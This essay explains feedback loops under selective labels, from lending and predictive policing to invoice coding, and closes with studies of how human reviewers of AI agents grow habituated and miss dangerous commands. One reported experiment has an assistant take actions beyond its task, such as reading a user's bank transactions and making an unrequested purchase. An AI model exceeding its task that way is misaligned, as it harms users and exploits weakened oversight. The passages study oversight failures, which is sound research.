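*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies models that change the population they make predictions about. Its simplest example shows that retraining can make the problem much worse even if the population never changes.

In a simple example, all of a lender's applicants would repay their loans. Nine in ten belong to a majority group with the feature x = −1, and the rest to a minority group with x = 1. The lender's model has one parameter, θ, which can range from 0 to some maximum, such as 5. An applicant's score is θx. The logistic formula from the previous section converts this score into a probability of repayment, and the lender accepts anyone who scores 0 or more.

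If the lender could see who would repay, the best value of θ would be 0. Any higher value would give the majority a repayment probability below one half, even though all of them would repay. With θ at 0, everyone gets a probability of one half and the lender accepts them all.

Now suppose the lender starts with θ at 0.1. The majority score −0.1, so the lender rejects them. The minority get loans, and all of them repay. When the lender retrains the model on these borrowers, a higher θ always fits better, because it raises the predicted probability for the minority and the data include nobody from the majority. One round of retraining therefore pushes θ to its limit of 5, and further rounds keep it there.

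The model now gives the minority a 99.3% chance of repaying and the majority a 0.7% chance. Its average loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, is 0.007 on the people it accepted, so a lender that checked only its borrowers would think the model was nearly perfect. On all applicants the loss is 4.5, compared with 0.69 if θ had been 0. Raising the maximum value of θ would make the loss on all applicants even larger.

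The example is deliberately extreme, and its model is too simple to give both groups a high score. Adding a constant term would make that possible, but the lender's data still wouldn't determine the right score for the majority, because all the repayments came from the minority.

### Assuming the worst within limits

Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping the rejected applicants in the training data and assuming the worst about them, within limits. For each rejected applicant, the lender needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the probability of repayment. If the true probability is p, the expected loss is

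ℓ₀ + pΔ

where ℓ₀ is the loss if the applicant would default, and Δ is the difference it makes to the loss if the applicant would repay. The lender doesn't know p, so the method replaces pΔ with

log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

This is a smooth formula that is at least as large as pΔ for every p between the limits. The model then trains on the ordinary loss for accepted applicants and on this pessimistic loss for the others.

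With the repair, retraining in the two-group example gives a θ of about 0.105 instead of 5, even if the lender knows nothing about the majority and sets l to 0 and u to 1. This raises the majority's predicted chance of repayment from 0.7% to 47%. The lender would still reject them, because their score is slightly below 0. If the lender knew that at least one in eight of them would repay, θ would fall to exactly 0 and the lender would accept everyone.

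The paper also gives a limit on how far one round of the repaired method can be from a round with every outcome known. For logistic regression, the limit is

‖G − Ḡ‖ ≤ (R/γ) × E[(1 − O)(u − l)]

G is the parameters after retraining with all the outcomes, and Ḡ is the parameters after retraining with the repair. O is 1 for an accepted applicant and 0 for a rejected one, so the average, E, counts the widths of the limits only for rejected applicants. R is the largest possible size of an applicant's list of features, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The possible error shrinks if the lender rejects fewer people or knows more about those it rejects.

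The bound can be very loose. In the two-group example, with l at 0 and u at 1, the bound is about 135, although θ can't exceed 5 and the actual error is 0.105. The bound is more useful for showing what reduces the error than for estimating its size.

To narrow the limits, the method assumes that similar applicants repay at similar rates, with the repayment probability changing by at most L per unit of difference in features. If applicants of one type repay at rate α, then applicants at distance d from them repay at a rate between α − Ld and α + Ld. With L at 0.15 and α at 0.60, for example, the range is 0.525 to 0.675 at a distance of half a unit and 0.30 to 0.90 at a distance of two units.

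Valdrighi and colleagues tested the repair in a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds of retraining. The average gap between the limits fell to about 0.08. The repaired model came closer to the solution with full information than any other method they tried, including training only on accepted applicants. Adding data from earlier versions of the model barely helped.

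In the main test, the researchers gave the method the correct value of L. Values up to 50% too high or too low made little difference in this simulation, but a real lender can't work out L from accepted applicants alone. In a separate experiment, they estimated L from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

The assumption of gradual change may suit credit scores better than accounting codes. An invoice for repairing a boiler may differ by a single word from one for replacing it, but the two belong under different codes, so limits based on similar invoices could exclude the right answer.

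### Guessing what rejected applicants would have done

Lenders have tried for decades to fill in the missing outcomes, a practice they call reject inference. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, review the main methods, each of which depends on an assumption about the people the lender turned away:

| Method | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cutoff | A model trained on accepted applicants scores the rejected ones, and a threshold divides them into good and bad risks | The model also works for rejected applicants |
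| Parcelling | The lender divides rejected applicants into score bands and labels a chosen share of each band as bad risks | Someone can say correctly how much riskier they are than accepted applicants with similar scores |
| Reweighting | Accepted applicants who resemble the wider population of applicants count for more in training | The recorded features explain the lender's decisions, and the lender accepted some applicants of every kind |
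| Heckman-type models | Two linked equations describe the lender's decision and the applicant's behaviour | The equations are right and their errors follow a normal distribution |

Several of these methods fail if the lender acted on facts missing from the data. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff who override a good score because the applicant has a court judgment against them. Suppose 5% of accepted applicants with a certain profile default. Staff reject others with the same recorded profile because of court judgments, and 30% of them would default. A model that uses only the recorded features will estimate a 5% risk for both groups, and reweighting can't fix this. Parcelling would correct the estimate for the rejected group only if someone knew to multiply the risk by six.

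Researchers can rarely check these guesses, because they don't know whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues had a set of loans that a lender had approved at random, and used it to test their method of labeling some rejected applicants and adding them to the training data. The method performed better than the alternatives, but they concluded that reject inference has only modest potential to improve credit scores. Trying too hard to remove the bias made predictions less accurate, because the guessed outcomes added errors.

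Earlier results were mixed. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) found little evidence in previous studies that the older techniques helped. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reported that two new models outperformed many existing ones. Kozodoi and colleagues warn that testing reject inference on previously accepted applicants, as most studies have done, gives misleading results. Such a test leaves out rejected applicants, whose outcomes the method is supposed to guess.

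They found that information about rejected applicants helped more in evaluating a model than in training it. Their evaluation method starts with an estimate of how likely each rejected applicant is to default, draws many possible sets of outcomes from those estimates, and averages the model's performance across them. Using this evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%. This method also depends on the starting estimates, but it includes the rejected applicants in the test.

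### Using other people's decisions

If several people make the decisions, their disagreements can help estimate some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100, and 18 of them reoffend. If the judge had released all 100, between 18 and 28 would have reoffended. A strict judge releases 60 of 100, and 9 reoffend, which leaves a wider range of 9 to 49. Because the assignment was random, the narrower range is a reasonable estimate for the strict judge's defendants as well.

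Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, extend this idea to training a model. The idea can help even when judges act on facts missing from the data, provided cases are assigned to judges at random. An exact answer requires a further assumption about how those facts affect both decisions and outcomes. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many situations, so they also show how to train a model using a range of possible answers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise derives only a range for cases in which a judge may have information missing from the data.

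Disagreement among experts doesn't help with cases that they all reject, so De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova suggest relying on agreement for these. Their method trains a model to predict the experts' decisions. If the model gives a case less than a 5% chance of acceptance, the method treats the experts' negative judgement as the true outcome and adds the case to the training data.

The researchers tried this with records of 47,305 children from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the county can see whether an investigation leads to a child's removal from home. Adding the workers' confident rejections made no difference to the model's overall performance, probably because there were few of them. It helped considerably in a partly artificial version of the data, but the researchers had built that version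 so that the rejections were correct.

Apparent agreement among experts can also come from one person's decisions. If a single call worker handles all the night shifts, a model may predict that worker's decisions with great confidence. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues therefore check whether a confident prediction reflects the decisions of several experts (*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, 2021). With this check, their method became better at identifying high-risk cases that a model trained only on removals from home had missed.

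Another option is to ask experts to estimate the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered, in many cases because doctors had withdrawn life support. Three to five experts reviewed each of these patients and estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had continued.

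Two models that performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes gave very different predictions for those with unknown outcomes. One model was trained only on known outcomes, and the other was also trained heavily on the experts' estimates. Each had about an 88% chance of correctly ranking a patient who recovered relative to one who didn't. For the patients with unknown outcomes, the first model's predictions differed from the experts' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points, and the second's by five.

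The second model's probabilities were much less accurate for patients with known outcomes, because it had lowered almost everyone's predicted chance of recovery. The experts might also be wrong about the patients whose outcomes were unknown. Doctors who are too pessimistic about a certain type of patient may withdraw life support and later estimate that such patients had little chance of recovery, and no data from those patients could prove them wrong.

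Expert agreement has the same weakness. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the observed data alone can't rule this out. Suppose a company's three clerks all learned from the same supervisor that a new boiler is a repair. They would reject the correct code, "Building equipment", every time, so comparing a strict clerk with a lenient one wouldn't expose the mistake. A method that relies on their agreement would record the code as wrong, with more confidence than if one of them had occasionally approved it.

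## When past approvals count as evidence for themselves

Three clerks who shared a wrong idea about boilers would make the same mistake whatever the assistant showed them. The score the assistant displays can also influence a clerk's verdicts, and the assistant then stores each resulting approval as if the clerk had reached it independently.

### A reviewer who partly follows the score

Suppose that a clerk who saw no score would approve a share q of the proposals for one supplier. (This is not the share that are right, since the clerk makes mistakes.) The assistant now displays a score c. The clerk judges the invoice independently with probability 1 − λ, and otherwise follows the score, approving with probability c. The chance of approval is

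(1 − λ)q + λc

If q is 0.80, the score is 0.95 and λ is 0.5, the clerk approves 87.5% of the time. Hisakado and Mori (2009), in *Phase transition and information cascade in a voting model*, analyse the same formula for an electorate in which some voters decide independently and others copy earlier votes.

Let the score be the share approved so far, without the two imaginary verdicts of the counting rule. After n verdicts, the next one changes the score by (y − c)/(n + 1), where y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. On average, y − c equals (1 − λ)(q − c), so each verdict closes a fraction (1 − λ)/(n + 1) of the gap between c and q. Over many verdicts, the expected gap shrinks in proportion to

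n^(−(1 − λ))

The gap halves when the total number of verdicts grows by a factor of 2^(1/(1 − λ)). The table starts with 19 approvals in 20 verdicts, a rate of 0.95, and a clerk whose own rate is 0.80, so the initial gap is 15 percentage points.

| λ | Factor needed to halve the gap | Total verdicts when the gap is 7.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 4 | about 80 |
| 0.8 | 32 | about 640 |
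| 0.9 | 1,024 | about 20,000 |
| 1 | none is enough | never |

The loop therefore corrects itself whenever λ is below 1, but the correction can come too late to matter. If the supplier sends one invoice a month, the clerk with λ at 0.8 would need more than fifty years to halve the error.

An ordinary calibration check would miss most of the problem. With λ at 0.8, the clerk approves 92% of proposals scored 0.95, so the score looks 3 points too high. Without seeing the score, the clerk would approve only 80% of them, so the full gap is 15 points. In general, the check shows only a fraction 1 − λ of the full gap.

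Copying also makes the score noisier. In Hisakado and Mori's equations, when λ is below one half, the random error is larger but shrinks at the usual rate. At λ = 0.4, 100 verdicts estimate q about as precisely as 20 independent ones would. Above one half, the error also shrinks more slowly. At λ = 0.8, halving it takes 32 times as many verdicts, instead of the usual four times. The beta distribution from the counting rule would be much too narrow because it assumes independent verdicts.

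Krishnamurthy and Hoiles (2015), in *Online Reputation and Polling Systems*, call the underlying mistake "data incest". People pass on opinions that already include other people's opinions, and whoever combines them counts each one as new information. The paper gives algorithms for removing the repeated part, but they depend on knowing who received information from whom, which a system that stores only "approved" does not record.

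For a human clerk, λ depends on anchoring. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gives a fairly direct estimate of λ for language model reviewers. In its experiment, models decided requests under written policies after seeing three past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions on those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised one DeepSeek model's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. In the formula, moving c from 0 to 1 raises the approval rate by λ, so this model's λ was about 0.39.

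The effect also appeared in clear cases. It was 41.5 points for requests that the model clearly tended to approve or deny when it saw no past cases, and 35.1 points for the rest. A warning that past decisions might have been recorded wrongly, and that the written criteria decide, reduced the overall effect to 21.8 points. Telling the model not to rely on past decisions reduced it less, to 29.1 points. Verdicts shifted towards the recorded decisions in four of the seven models tested, so a builder would have to measure the effect in the model they use.

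Reviewers may still see the history of past decisions even when the number is hidden. In a walkthrough by Shukla and colleagues, Hedwig shows the developer a line reporting six prior approvals and no prior denials.

### Pólya's urn

At λ = 1 the clerk's own judgement has no effect, and the process becomes a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Red balls stand for approvals, black balls for rejections, and the share of red balls for the score c. A clerk who follows only the score approves with probability c, which is also the probability of drawing a red ball.

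The urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the first draw is red, the share of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second red draw raises it to 3/4. Later draws matter less because the urn holds more balls, so the share eventually settles, but every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The colour drawn first has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority. In the same way, two suppliers with identical invoices could finish with scores of 0.3 and 0.9.

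A longer history reduces the role of chance but doesn't remove it. With 18 red balls and 2 black at the start, the final share of red averages 0.90, but it has about a 25% chance of ending above 0.95 and an 8% chance of ending below 0.80.

The urn produces any given sequence of approvals and rejections with the same probability as a clerk who judges each invoice independently, with a fixed approval rate picked at random between 0 and 1 at the start. So no statistical test on one supplier's verdicts can distinguish the two kinds of clerk. To tell them apart, someone would have to hide or change the score and see whether the verdicts change.

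### A reviewer who relaxes above a threshold

Real reviewers may not approve proposals in proportion to the score. Suppose a clerk reads carefully and approves 60% of proposals when the score is below 0.70 or absent, but skims and approves 95% when it is 0.70 or higher. The proposals are equally good in both cases.

This makes the score stable at both 0.60, where the clerk approves 60%, and 0.95, where the clerk approves 95%. The score is perfectly calibrated as a forecast of the verdict at both points, so calibration can't show which one reflects careful reading.

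Early verdicts determine whether a pattern's score settles at 0.95 or 0.60. Suppose the assistant first displays a score after 20 verdicts, and the clerk has been approving 60% of the time. There is a 25% chance of at least 14 approvals, which puts the score at 0.70 or above. Some of these patterns later fall below 0.70, and some of the others rise above it. In the end, about a third settle at 0.95 and the rest at 0.60. If the assistant waits for 100 verdicts before displaying a score, only about 4% settle at 0.95.

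Let f(c) be the chance of approval when the score is c. In *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes*, Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980) prove that if f is continuous, the score converges to a value at which f(c) = c. They also prove that if f also stays strictly between 0 and 1, the score has a positive chance of converging to any such value where the slope of f is below 1, and no chance where the slope is above 1.

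On a graph of f, the stable points are therefore where the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below. The λ model is a straight line with slope λ, so it crosses only once, at q. A curve that climbs steeply from 60% to 95% around a score of 0.70 crosses three times. The middle crossing is unstable and separates the scores that tend to fall from those that tend to rise.

The same thing happens when people follow a majority. In Hisakado and Mori (2011), *Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model*, some voters always choose whatever most of the last few voters chose. If these followers look at three or more earlier votes and make up a large enough share of the electorate, the vote can settle with either most voters right or most voters wrong. If they see fewer than three votes, the followers do no worse than the independent voters.

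An experiment with human participants suggests that early decisions have a more lasting influence when the right answer is harder to judge. *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment* (Hino, Irie and colleagues, 2015) describes how people took turns guessing which of two urns of coloured balls the researchers had chosen. When each person's private clue was right only five or six times in nine, the researchers concluded that the first person's guess would influence later ones indefinitely. When the clue was right seven or eight times in nine, the influence died away. By analogy, the first few verdicts should matter more for boilers, where the right code is hard to judge, than for stationery.

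### When nobody reviews the proposal

As the run of nineteen approvals showed, a lucky start can carry a pattern past the threshold for auto-approval. Suppose the assistant auto-approves any pattern with at least 20 verdicts and a score of 0.90 or more. The clerk ignores the score, so λ is 0, and would approve 80% of the proposals in the long run. The chance of 18 or more approvals in the first 20 is

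0.137 + 0.058 + 0.012 ≈ 0.21

A company with 200 such patterns would auto-approve about 41 of them by chance. If the assistant rechecks the score against the threshold after every later verdict, just under a quarter of the patterns eventually pass.

Suppose a pattern passes with 18 approvals in 20, and 180 more invoices then arrive. The company might log each auto-approval as an approval, perhaps because its database has a single field for "approved". The record would then contain 198 approvals in 200, and the score would rise to 0.99 although nobody had looked at the new invoices. If the company doesn't log the auto-approvals, the score stays at 0.90, which is still 10 points too high.

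The company can fix the false approvals in its records by keeping human and automatic approvals separate. That would bring the score back down to 0.90 but no lower, because the company has no new verdicts. To correct the rest of the error, someone has to review some of the invoices that would otherwise be approved automatically.

Neither repair does the other's job. Suppose the clerk reviews nine of the 180 invoices, picked at random, and approves seven:

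| | No further review | Clerk reviews 9 of the 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-approvals logged as approvals | 198 of 200, or 0.99 | 196 of 200, or 0.98 |
| Auto-approvals not logged | 18 of 20, or 0.90 | 25 of 29, or 0.86 |

With both repairs, the score falls below the threshold and the clerk sees these invoices again. If the company still logs auto-approvals as approvals, the clerk's two rejections barely lower the score, because it also counts 171 automatic approvals.

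Machine-learning researchers know the logging fault from pseudo-labelling, in which a model labels new examples and then trains on its own labels. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) uses the term "confirmation bias" for a model fitting its own wrong labels. One remedy in the paper is to include a minimum number of properly labelled examples in every batch of training data. Builders can also prevent the confusion by recording whether a rule, a classifier or a person assigned each label, as the labelling system in *LP Mining with LP2Graph* (2026) does.

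According to *Automating Coding with Machine Learning*, Dooap's invoice software can apply its best prediction to an incoming invoice when a percentage exceeds a set minimum, which is 50% by default. The same page warns customers not to read the percentage strictly as a measure of accuracy. A Dooap demonstration video shows the threshold set at 90%. A feedback loop forms if the software learns from posted invoices and an automatically chosen code passes through unchanged, because the software then learns from its own prediction.

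Hedwig should mostly avoid the logging fault, because its weights change only after the developer makes a decision. Scores above 0.90 could still freeze, but they also depend on past test failures, and tests run whether or not the developer has looked at the change. The test results therefore provide information even when Hedwig doesn't request a review.

### Patrols that find crime where they are sent

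The value of such an outside source is clearest in research on predictive policing, where software uses crime records to decide where to send officers. The officers record the crimes they find, and those records guide the next day's patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as an urn of coloured balls. Each day one officer visits area A or area B, with probabilities proportional to the crimes on record in each. If the officer finds a crime, it is added to the record, which corresponds to adding a ball of that area's colour to the urn.

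If the areas have equal crime rates, this is a Pólya urn that runs more slowly because some visits find nothing. The long-run share of patrols is random, with a distribution that depends only on the starting records, so the system never learns that the areas are alike.

If patrols find crime at even slightly different rates in two areas, one area eventually gets every patrol. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance on a visit to B. When patrols are split equally, B produces 52.4% of the new records, so its share of patrols rises. At a 60% share of patrols, it produces 62.3% of the new records. B's share of new records always exceeds its share of patrols, so its share of patrols keeps rising.

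This can take a very long time. If each area starts with 100 recorded crimes, then, ignoring chance, the model needs about 300,000 records before B has twice as many as A. The loop runs much faster when the rates are further apart or the system discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated software that trains only on recent data by giving each ball a 1% chance of being removed after every round.

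The simulation used estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. One comparison was between the two areas with the most recorded incidents. The first started with 609 incidents and had an estimated 3.69 new crimes a day, while the second started with 379 and had an estimated 2.82. Assigning patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of officers to the first area, but the simulation ended up sending all of them there.

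#### Crimes that the public reports

Residents also report crimes, including in areas that the police didn't visit. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the urn, assuming that people report crime at the true rate. Under this assumption, the reports reduce the error but don't eliminate it.

The formula in the paper implies that even a modest flow of reports makes a large difference. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, area B should get 52.4% of patrols. Without reports, it ends up with 100%. If reports have a tenth of the weight in the data, it gets about 62%, and if they have half the weight, it gets 53.6%. For the two busiest Oakland areas, giving reports half the weight lowers the first area's share from 100% to about 60%. The correct share is 56.7%.

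The researchers were less optimistic. They noted that PredPol, a commercial system whose published method they also simulated, still seemed prone to runaway feedback even when the data included many reports. They also acknowledged considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. For the invoice assistant, an auditor's findings could serve the same purpose as public reports, provided the auditor doesn't use the assistant's score to choose what to check.

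#### Discounting what the system went looking for

To correct for this, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that officers discover, with a larger share discarded in areas the police visit more often. If 90% of patrols go to area A, the system drops 90% of the discovered crimes from A and 10% of those from B. Suppose both areas have a 10% crime rate and the officer makes 100 visits, 90 of them to A. The officer finds about nine crimes in A and one in B. The system then keeps an average of 0.9 from each area, which correctly reflects their equal crime rates. Giving records from frequently visited areas less weight has the same effect, and statisticians have long used such weights in surveys.

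This correction changes only the software's input data, so it works without access to the model's internals. In the urn simulations, the patrols converged to the correct shares. In 300 simulated one-year runs of PredPol, the uncorrected predictions varied widely from run to run, while the corrected ones stayed around the right ratio, though still with some noise.

The correction needs overlap, which here means at least some visits to every area. A fixed auto-approval threshold prevents overlap because the clerk never reviews the invoices above it. If the clerk instead reviewed a random 5% of those invoices, the company could count each of these verdicts twenty times and get an unbiased but noisy estimate of the clerk's approval rate.

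#### Tests with real crime records

Assuming two areas and constant crime rates keeps the mathematics manageable, but real cities are more complicated. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols using crime records from Baltimore. They compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, an older approach that sends officers to places with many recorded crimes. They tested both in eight settings, which differed in the number of officers, the type of crime and whether the public reported any of it.

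With PredPol, patrols became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods, relative to crime, in all eight settings. With the older method, this happened in six settings when it used one month of records and in three when it used a longer history. A simple rule can therefore create a feedback loop too, and using a longer history seems to slow the loop, as it does in the urn. PredPol still detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings.

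The racial effects were less steady than in the urn model. Gaps between Black and White neighbourhoods sometimes narrowed and then seemed likely to widen in the other direction, because real crime patterns shifted during the year. When PredPol used all crime records, the trend in most settings was towards White neighbourhoods, but with aggravated assaults alone it was more towards Black ones. The simulation assumes that all crimes were recorded and that patrols have no effect on crime, so its results are better evidence about the software than about Baltimore.

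Semsar and colleagues also review earlier studies, including a randomised trial of a predictive policing system. In that trial, Brantingham and colleagues found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when the software chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did, but they did not examine where patrols concentrate after long use. In another of the studies, Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá using only victims' reports, with no feedback from patrols. The models still predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims were less likely to report crimes, which shows that an outside source of information can weaken a feedback loop but add its own bias.

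### Beliefs that experience never contradicts

In what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, people can keep acting on a mistaken belief because they never see evidence against it. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it as one in which each person does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens but may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. A Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, requires everyone's beliefs about the others' strategies to be correct, including for moves that nobody makes.

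Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, illustrate this with a government that chooses between high and low redistribution. Under high redistribution people don't invest, and the result is worth 1.5 to the government. The government believes that people wouldn't invest under low redistribution either, which would make that policy worth only 1. In fact they would invest, and the policy would be worth 2. The government never tries low redistribution, so it never sees evidence against its belief.

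As with the hot stove effect, the opposite mistake of trying a bad policy is easier to correct, because the government will see the policy fail.

The invoice assistant can also get stuck on an untested prediction. Suppose it always codes boilers as "Repairs and maintenance", which it predicts the clerk will approve 90% of the time, and the clerk's decisions keep confirming this. It predicts only 30% approval for "Building equipment" because the clerk rejected that code a few times early on. The clerk has since taken a course and would now approve that code 95% of the time, but the assistant never proposes it.

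The low score here has no effect on the clerk and persists only because the assistant never tests it, unlike the high score of 0.70, which becomes true because it leads the clerk to relax.

Laboratory games suggest that errors of this kind can be costly. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Fudenberg and Levine report that proposers lost three to five times as much by not knowing whether other offers would be accepted as responders lost by knowingly turning money down. Players in such experiments typically get only about ten rounds, so they have little reason to try alternatives.

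Correcting a mistaken belief about a neglected option requires trying that option often enough. Fudenberg and Levine argue that patient decision-makers will experiment more, because they give more weight to the later benefits of what they learn. Accidental variation can also help: Fudenberg and Levine doubt that firms stay wrong for long about the effect of small price changes, since prices and competitors vary all the time.

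A trial that is too small can also lead to the wrong conclusion. In another of their examples, an international agency decides whether two countries should grant monopolies to foreign investors. Occasionally one country refuses, and all the investment goes to the other. The agency concludes that refusing is worth nothing and granting a monopoly is worth 3.3 on average. But if both countries refused, the investors would have no better place to go, and each country's policy would be worth 4.

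Similarly, a clerk who had approved thirty boilers as repairs might reject the code "Building equipment" on the next boiler invoice because it would be inconsistent with the others. The same clerk might accept the code if the assistant proposed correcting all thirty-one together.

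## How reviewers change as approvals accumulate

A clerk who has approved thirty boilers as repairs may review the next one less carefully than the first. In the calculations so far, the clerk has mostly had fixed habits, such as approving 60% of wrong codes, but people change as they review. They may learn what a system does well, grow tired of checking it, or adopt its way of classifying cases.

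*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on how human review can go wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, and it can affect the first case a person sees. Approval fatigue builds up as people approve one request after another and stop looking closely at them. It overlaps with habituation, in which people notice familiar requests less, but rest may relieve fatigue without reversing habituation.

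### Reviewers of AI-written code

GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, calls a proposed change a pull request. A reviewer can approve it, ask for changes, or only comment. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents. Together they gave 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. The researchers grouped the reviews into ten stages of experience, from people's first reviews to their latest.

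| Stage of experience | Approved | Asked for changes | Only commented |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 27.9% | 11.2% | 60.9% |
| Fifth tenth | 33.3% | 6.2% | 60.5% |
| Last tenth | 42.4% | 5.6% | 52.0% |

A system that learned from these reviews would probably ignore comment-only reviews, since they contain no clear verdict. Among the remaining reviews, the approval rate rises from 71% to 88%.

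Between the first and second halves of their records, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest stayed the same. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. The typical delay between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but that includes the time a request spends waiting, so it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading.

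Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was usually good. They may have had a growing backlog and approved more to clear it. Or they may have become habituated and inspected the code less closely.

It seems unlikely that reviewers became more lenient in general, because their approval rate for human-written code in the same projects did not rise. In January, they approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of those written by people. By June, the rate for people had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents. The comparison is much less reliable after June, because July had only 207 reviews of human-written code.

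The agents' pull requests did not get smaller either, so reviewers weren't just approving shorter changes. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval of Copilot, Devin and Codex rose by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. This suggests a change in the reviewers more than an improvement in one product, but developers updated all these agents during the year.

The researchers also tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the date, and found that experience predicted approval better. The two are hard to separate because each reviewer's experience grows over time, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer.

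Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most. They argue that reviewers who had only gained well-founded trust would have approved more while inspecting the code just as closely. That standard seems too strict, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write, and someone with good reason to trust an agent can sensibly spend less time checking its code.

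The study did not measure code quality, so the rise in approvals could have been justified by better work from the agents, or it could mean that more bad code was getting through.

### Missing a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which ask whether the agent may do something such as run a command, but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. It also reports a test of attention in which the researchers knew the right answer, which makes the results easier to interpret.

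Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for commands as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone can't establish this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were acceptable. The contrast with plans is better evidence, since users of the same product reject those much more often. Even so, a plan contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one just to improve it.

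People may also have decided to leave the details to the agent. In a separate analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about carrying out the plan.

An outside company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. In total, 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

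In the earlier formula for approval rates, f is the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer approves. Here f rose from about 0.83 early on to 0.95 later. This increase would be hard to see in the approval log. Suppose 2% of an agent's commands are dangerous and the reviewer always approves 98% of the safe ones. The approval rate would go from 97.7% to 97.9%, while the share of dangerous commands that the reviewer caught would fall by more than two-thirds.

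The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. Developers protecting a real project might be more careful. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

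Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the figures to explain why an automated check would replace most of these prompts by default, and that decision looks better if human review works badly. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI software, wanted more independent confirmation of the post's claims about defending agents against malicious instructions, but accepted that confirmation fatigue is real.

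People did much better in a shorter and quite different experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these seven. A second group, who decided only on actions that a language model flagged as doubtful, approved 46%.

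A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They mostly chose "ask", and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the people who decided on every action, so fewer prompts did not lead to stricter decisions. The comparison is imperfect because the third group's own rules determined which actions they saw. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

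Several differences could explain why Yan's participants refused more often than Anthropic's testers. The study took about 11 minutes, the prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were excessive. A reviewer who often finds something to refuse has more reason to keep looking. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might welcome an unrequested offer to call the airport.

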